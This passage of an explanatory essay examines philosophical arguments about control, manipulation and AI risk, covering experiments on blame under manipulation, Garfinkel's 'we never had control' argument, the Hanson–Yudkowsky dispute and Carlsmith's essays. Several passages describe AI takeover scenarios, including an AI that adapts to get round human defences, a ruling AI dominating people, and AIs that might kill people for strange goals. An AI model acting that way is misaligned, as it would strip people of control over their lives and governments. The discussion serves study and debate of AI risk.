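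Pereboom's argument is about whether Plum deserves blame. Even if he is right that Plum deserves equally little in all four cases, it doesn't follow that someone controls Plum in all four. In the first case, the neuroscientists can correct him if he hesitates. In the second, they can't correct him after their initial intervention. Diana needs no feedback because she knows in advance how every possible egg would turn out, so she exercises all her control when she picks one. In the fourth case, no one has a plan for Plum, which is why Dennett held that the past causes what people do without controlling them.

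### What most people think

Manipulation arguments rely on intuitions about cases, so psychologists have tested whether other people share them. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), told 78 American adults about a government in 1950s Eastern Europe that destroyed farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village and killed innocent people. In one version the government planned all of this to start a war, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew nothing about any plan, but participants blamed them less when there was one, with an average rating of 4.35 compared with 5.32.

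The two governments behaved differently in other ways, so a follow-up with 334 people kept the plot the same and varied whether the workers attacked the village the government intended or a different one. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants blamed the government equally in both versions, so they weren't just shifting blame from one party to the other.

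In another study of 300 people, with four different stories, participants were much more likely to agree that the manipulator *made* the others act if the manipulation was deliberate. They didn't think the situation itself had put any more pressure on the people being manipulated. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see someone as under remote control when their actions match another person's plan.

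In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which part of manipulation has this effect in seven experiments, each with 480 Americans. In one of their six stories, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug gives the businessman an overwhelming desire to kill, and he knocks over a table to kill a man. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than get scalded.

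Participants rated the businessman's free will, blame, moral responsibility and causal role from 1 to 7. The table averages these ratings across all six stories, for versions in which the person in the businessman's position meant to kill.

| What the manipulator adds | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below, compared with an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 | 2.22 |
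| Intending the other person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 | 0.36 |
| Also intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | 0.57 |
| Also bypassing the other person's reasoning, as the drug does | 5.42 | 3.63 | 1.79 |

It made no difference whether a human or a pigeon accidentally dropped the nut. A manipulator's intentions lowered the other person's responsibility a little, and bypassing that person's reasoning lowered it a lot. The two smaller effects may not be about control, because they also occurred in the other direction. Participants held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill, though the businessman had no influence over the tourist. Sharing a goal with someone else seems to reduce a person's responsibility slightly, whoever acts first. This could explain some of what Phillips and Shaw found, since the government in their study never bypassed the workers' reasoning.

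Murray and Lombrozo think their results undermine manipulation arguments. Most people excuse the manipulated person only when something bypasses their reasoning, and determinism doesn't do that, because in a deterministic world people still act on what they think. This supports the soft-line reply, but the difference they found is whether the person's reasoning is bypassed, and a blind cause could do that too. Their experiments didn't test such a cause, because reasoning was bypassed only by deliberate manipulators. An earlier study by Adam Feltz, which they cite, found that a brain tumour with similar effects excused people less than a deliberate manipulator did. So ordinary judgements of blame do seem to depend partly on whether an agent was responsible for the manipulation. But all these studies measured how much people blamed the person affected, and none measured how bad they thought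 it was to be that person.

### Fighting back

Agents and forces also differ in what people can do about them. An agent can adjust when people resist it.

Suppose a town lies between two river banks, and 70 per cent of floods come over the north bank and 30 per cent over the south. The town can afford to raise only one bank. It should raise the north one, so that only 30 per cent of floods reach it. Now suppose the danger is raiders who can come from either side. If they can see which side the town has fortified, they will always attack the other one. If they can't see this but know how the townspeople think, the town can do no better than toss a coin, and half the raids will succeed. The raiders may be no stronger than the river, but they are harder to stop because they respond to the defence.

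How much harder it is to resist an agent than a force depends on whether the agent can make new plans. Pettit distinguishes agents that make new plans for new situations from those that choose from a fixed set, such as lifeguards who have drilled for cramp, currents and rocks. A town could stop raiders who knew only two routes by blocking both, but that wouldn't stop an AI that could devise a third.

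However, the town can pay the raiders to stay away, threaten revenge, or catch them and put them on trial, none of which it can do to a river. It can bargain only if the raiders want something it has, and it can punish them only if it is strong enough. An AI that needed nothing from people and had no reason to fear them could get round their defences as raiders can, but people could no more buy it off or punish it than they could a river. This is a better reason than any in the debate about blame to fear a powerful AI more than an equally powerful force.

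Competition falls somewhere between the river and the raiders. As a whole it doesn't look for ways around a new law, but the competing firms do, and some will find one. People can't negotiate with competitive pressure, but they can negotiate with the firms or regulate them.

### When control over others is good

If it is bad for an agent to control people, it might also be bad for people to control some other agents. Nyholm (2022) points out in *A new control problem* that writers on AI risk usually treat human control as good and its loss as bad. In the rest of life, whether control is good depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control, often for its own sake, but they think it wrong in itself to control another adult. More control isn't always safer either. A self-driving car that obeyed every order might stop suddenly on a motorway because a passenger told it to.

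Nyholm applies this to AI by asking what each system resembles. When someone uses an AI to pursue their goals, it can be an extension of their agency, so controlling it is a kind of self-control. A hospital or an army unit can also show or lack this virtue. But a robot that looks and behaves like a person creates a dilemma, because it may be dangerous not to control it, yet complete control over it would represent one person's mastery of another. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever really be persons, so he mainly objects to what such control would symbolise. He recommends not building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

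This objection is much weaker than the one to slavery, because there is no victim, and a company could answer it by giving the robot wheels and no face. It would be far stronger if Nyholm were mistaken about whether robots could be persons, and changing the robot's appearance would then only make the wrong done to it harder to see.

In a 2023 reply, Vacek argues that people should want considerable but not complete control over AI. An AI that needed approval for every move would save nobody any work. Vacek also denies that controlling other people is always wrong. Teachers control pupils and employers control staff, and they would be doing their jobs badly if they didn't. This control is acceptable because it has limits. For example, a manager can tell an accountant which accounts to check, but not which church to attend.

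Pettit's account helps explain why those limits matter. The manager doesn't dominate the accountant if the law protects her private life and she can afford to leave, even though he directs her work all day. Similarly, if a hospital let an AI schedule operations, the surgeons would have to follow its timetable, but it wouldn't dominate them as long as they could question its decisions, overrule it in an emergency and have it replaced.

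## Whether "we never had control" answers the fear of AI

A hospital that can replace its scheduling AI has something to lose if the AI becomes impossible to replace. It is less clear that humanity as a whole has anything similar to lose. Nobody could have cancelled the spread of farming or the growth of industry, and some people infer that AI can't take away a control that never existed. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

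1. People can lose only what they have.
2. Humanity has never controlled its own future.
3. So AI cannot take control of the future from humanity.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a careful case for the second premise in an online post. After people took up farming, states grew more complex, slavery became common, diseases spread, and divisions of class and gender hardened, but no one chose these changes. Nobody chose the modern world either, or fully understood it as it arrived. Garfinkel thinks no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random. Assadi's account of farming and Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* support the same conclusion.

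Garfinkel still thinks AI could lead to a deeply alienating future. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes him as a supporter of AI safety work who wants its arguments examined more closely. He objects that the phrase "losing control of our future" doesn't make clear what people are afraid of. The argument that we never had control answers their fear only if they are afraid of losing control itself.

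The second premise is also slightly too strong, and "hardly ever" would be more accurate than "never". In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, someone pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, though the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that culture can have large and lasting effects, and he gave the early Christians as an example of a group with lasting influence. They wanted other people to share their faith, and about two billion now do, which is closer to control than anything the first farmers achieved. But he thinks technology and economic change matter more over very long periods. He guesses that without them, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Most of the argument therefore still holds.

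### Control of what?

The premise is about the long-run future, but someone who fears AI may be thinking about their job, their government or a machine that won't switch off. In Garfinkel's own example, if an early state captured a forager and put him to work in its fields, he lost nearly all control over his life. Hearing that foragers had never controlled the course of civilisation would not have comforted him.

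The table gives rough judgements of how much control a person has at four levels. In the third column, one AI rules everyone, and in the last, many AIs compete and none rules.

| | Forager 12,000 years ago | Citizen of a democracy today | Person under a ruling AI | Person among competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Their own life** | A lot, within the limits of hunger and disease | A lot, especially with money | Whatever the AI allows | Depends on what they own or can still sell |
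| **An AI system** | There are none | Usually enough to stop it | None over the one that rules | Perhaps over their own assistant |
| **Their band or government** | A large say in a small group | A small say in a large one | None that the AI can't overrule | A vote, possibly with little effect |
| **The long-run future** | Almost none | Very little | None | Almost none |

The argument that we never had control is right about the bottom row, which hardly changes, but it doesn't apply to the other rows, where a citizen today has a lot to lose.

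Garfinkel makes this point with *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep people unconscious in pods and feed their brains a simulated world. He says those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but much less control over their own lives. The second claim is complicated, because people inside the simulation still choose their breakfast and change jobs. They might do fairly well on an ordinary day by the test of setting and reaching goals. But they can't leave, and the machines can rewrite their surroundings at any moment, so they are at least dominated in Pettit's sense.

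### Three clearer fears

Garfinkel suggested three ways to say more exactly what might go wrong with AI:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating and making some of its choices permanent.

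An AI takeover could differ from earlier kinds of oppression by taking control from even the most powerful people. A slave had very little control, but the slave's owner had a great deal. Under a ruling AI, there might be no person in the owner's position.

Dissatisfaction is a less reliable sign of a bad future. An AI that wanted a quiet population might breed or train people to be content with very little, and they would then report no problem. Someone today could still object to that future on their behalf. People in a much better world might also complain more than their ancestors did if their expectations had risen faster than their living standards.

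Both of these fears concern how life turns out, which Garfinkel separates from how much freedom people have to choose it. He thinks the change AI brings could be much worse by today's values than farming was by foragers' values, even if people have no less say over it than the foragers had. One participant in the discussion had taken "losing control" to mean that the future would turn out worse by the standards of people alive now. On that reading, people could "lose control" of a future they never steered, and they could reasonably fear this, just as a farmer can fear a drought without ever having controlled the weather.

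The missed opportunity directly answers the first premise, because people can be deprived of control they haven't yet gained, like the child whose trustee spends the inheritance. Another reply to Garfinkel described the fear as one of losing humanity's potential to control its future. Such a loss requires only that the potential exists.

A third reply made the bolder claim that the arrival of AI is humanity's first and last opportunity of this kind, because something will take control permanently and the only open question is what. This is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several, but the stakes would be much higher if it were true. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is one of several opportunities and a 10 per cent chance that it is the only one, and that missing the only one would be ten times as bad. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5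 if there are several opportunities and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if there is only one, so the less likely possibility deserves more attention. But nobody has a good way to estimate these numbers, and the same arithmetic would justify giving more attention to any unlikely claim that somebody made sound important enough.

Garfinkel adds that missing the opportunity would be bad only if whoever seized it would have chosen something better than what would happen anyway. A dictator who united the world and made its laws permanent would also have seized the opportunity.

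### Fear of AI as fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of change. He thinks people's descendants were always going to differ from them and displace them, whether or not those descendants were machines. He assumes that culture can make people value very different things, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.

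If culture kept up with a pace of change fifty times today's, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Middle-aged people would live alongside younger people who had more power than they did and whose values baffled them. Hanson thinks an AI takeover differs from this mainly in that the descendants are made of metal, the change is even faster, and one system, rather than a whole society, displaces people.

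Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used this comparison against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just come out. In his summary, they argue that how a mind was formed is a poor guide to what it will want in new conditions. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, for example, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a powerful AI would likewise want something strange and would kill people to get it. Hanson objects that this reasoning proves too much, because selection and training will also change our human descendants. It would imply that they too will want strange things and kill anyone weaker than themselves.

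It is a good objection to anyone who relies on unpredictability alone. But people do know some things about their descendants. Children born in 2150 will probably have brains much like ours, and someone will have brought them up. Garfinkel, who shares much of Hanson's view of history, thinks that human biology strongly favours some values over others and that an AI need not have the same leanings. Hanson sees much less difference between our descendants and AIs, because he thinks culture already makes people very pliable.

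Hanson also suspects that training reveals something about what a mind will want. In a reply, Falk Lieder argued that even the taste for artificial sweeteners was foreseeable. An animal needs some way to detect sugar, a simple detector will respond to anything similar enough, and nothing selected against responding to substances that didn't exist yet. Developers might be able to predict some of an AI's odd preferences in the same way and prevent them. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in this way. If he is right, developers could know that an AI would acquire some strange goals without knowing which ones.

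The comparison with descendants also leaves out how the displacement happens. Most people accept that their grandchildren will run the world one day, but they would feel differently if their grandchildren killed them to take over. Hanson hopes that displaced people could retire and live off their investments, but he admits that very fast cultural change would put this at risk even without AI. He also points out that anyone who expects AIs to be far more dangerous than human descendants must be confident that the humans wouldn't kill their elders. That confidence seems fairly reasonable for descendants who grew up among the people they were replacing, but less so for those in his own forecast, who might be as distant from their elders as we are from the Middle Ages.

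### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up Hanson's challenge in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays mainly about what entitles people to shape a future that others will live in. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Carlsmith warns that people don't need this much philosophy to object to AI systems that might kill everyone.

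Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too optimistic about AI. Training an AI to do useful work doesn't guarantee it will have anything like human values, and laws that protect people's lives and property may stop working once AIs hold most of the power needed to enforce them. But he accepts that Yudkowsky's argument that value is "fragile" also applies to people. Yudkowsky argues that a goal slightly different from the right one would produce a worthless world if something powerful enough pursued it to the limit.

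Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* applies this to two kinds of utilitarian, one who wants as much happiness as possible and one who cares only about preventing suffering. They might give to the same charities today, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. If value is that fragile, hardly anyone could trust their best friend with total power. Carlsmith infers that the danger comes partly from anyone having such power, and that people with different values have lived together partly because none of them had it.

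Dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough, he adds, if none of them cared about people and people had nothing to offer them. One commenter replied that population growth also adds people with different values and shrinks each person's share of power, yet few people are worse off because there are eight billion others. The comparison is reassuring as long as the newcomers trade with everyone else and obey the same laws. The commenter allowed that warlike AIs, or AIs that united against people, could be different.

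Carlsmith disagrees with Hanson about what follows from the comparison. Suppose human values would drift until our descendants made a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought. That would give us a reason to worry about our descendants as well as about AI, and it wouldn't make either prospect better.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and that creatures who loved suffering would be glad of theirs too. He suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood everything that had changed. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then making slavery permanent would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks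 might be horrified by us even after hearing our reasons, and their example gives us no reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us.

This reply seems right, but it leads towards controlling the future more tightly, which makes Carlsmith uneasy. *On the abolition of man* discusses C. S. Lewis's argument, made in the 1940s, that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. He thought that if one generation learned to decide what all later ones would value, its descendants would be the weakest people in history, however good their machines. This is a problem for the idea of humanity seizing its last opportunity, because in practice one generation would take control and every later one would live with its choices. Carlsmith grants that even if everyone alive had a vote, they would be a tiny minority of the people affected.

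But he denies that shaping the future has to be tyranny. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a different button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is happy to exist. This doesn't enslave Bob or alter Alice, so it is very different from breaking into Alice's house to rewire her brain. Like Mele's Ernie, Bob makes his own decisions, even if someone foresaw them.

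Carlsmith thinks training an AI can look more like the break-in, because developers repeatedly adjust a system that might at some stage have goals of its own, rather than writing a finished mind from scratch. If such systems matter morally, this could amount to brainwashing. He would allow it in some cases. He argues that if it is permissible to shoot a Nazi who is about to kill five children, it is also permissible to fire a dart that makes him permanently kind. But if Alice lived peacefully and stacked paperclips in her own backyard, other people's dislike of paperclips wouldn't justify using the dart on her.

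Declining to influence what future people value isn't automatically innocent either, because chance, competition and less scrupulous groups will influence it instead. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith gave smallpox as an example of something natural that people were right to end. Its eradication was deliberate and benefits every later generation, so it is also a small exception to the claim that humanity has never controlled its future. Carlsmith praises this kind of control in the last essay of the series so that readers don't conclude that restraint is always wiser.

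Carlsmith relies on norms people already use with each other, such as consent, tolerance, and a preference for argument over force, and doesn't offer a rule for how much control is too much. These norms are easier to apply to a neighbour than to people who don't exist yet and can't consent. It might be worth waiting for a better answer. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that humanity's future might last a billion years, so it could spend far more than ten of them on the question before letting its descendants drift wherever evolution takes them. The danger is that a temporary halt could become permanent.

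### Why obedience isn't enough

The "never had control" argument is more useful against a common hope about AI than against the fear of it. The hope is that humanity will be in control of its future if developers solve alignment, so that AI systems do what their users intend. But if competition decided most of the large changes in history, giving every competitor an obedient AI won't end the competition.

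Garfinkel notes that all three outcomes he describes could happen with AI systems that behave roughly as their users want. He compares a missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree, and better engineering wouldn't have saved it. Gradual disempowerment wouldn't require disobedient AI either, as David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in 2025.

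In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith examined how human values might lose out even if AI systems were obedient. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to fight well, because the guard supplies the labour and the parent supplies the goal. Similarly, people might hand all their work to AI systems that still pursue human goals. That would protect human values only if holding them weren't itself a competitive disadvantage.

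Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth and equally obedient AI. One reinvests everything, and its wealth grows by 20 per cent a year. The other spends part of its income on a pleasant life for its people, and its wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. After 50 years the second group has about 30 per cent of the total wealth, and after 200 years about 3 per cent. It is still far richer than it was at the start, so this need not be a disaster, but it becomes one if the first group can use its lead to take what the second has.

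An agreement to slow down would help if both groups disliked the race, as the two fish farmers disliked their dirty lake. Carlsmith is more worried about competitors he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume. They would have no reason to sign, because they want the race. He doesn't claim that such competitors will exist, and much depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that the usual worry about competition between AIs assumes that human values make their holders less competitive. Some of these values may make them more competitive. For example, a group whose members keep their promises can trade with strangers and spend less on guards.

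Garfinkel thinks the history of farming and industry should make coordination research look more valuable, relative to alignment research, to anyone who had assumed that alignment was nearly sufficient. Alignment would still be necessary, because governments that agreed on everything could not carry out their agreement with AI systems that did not follow their instructions.
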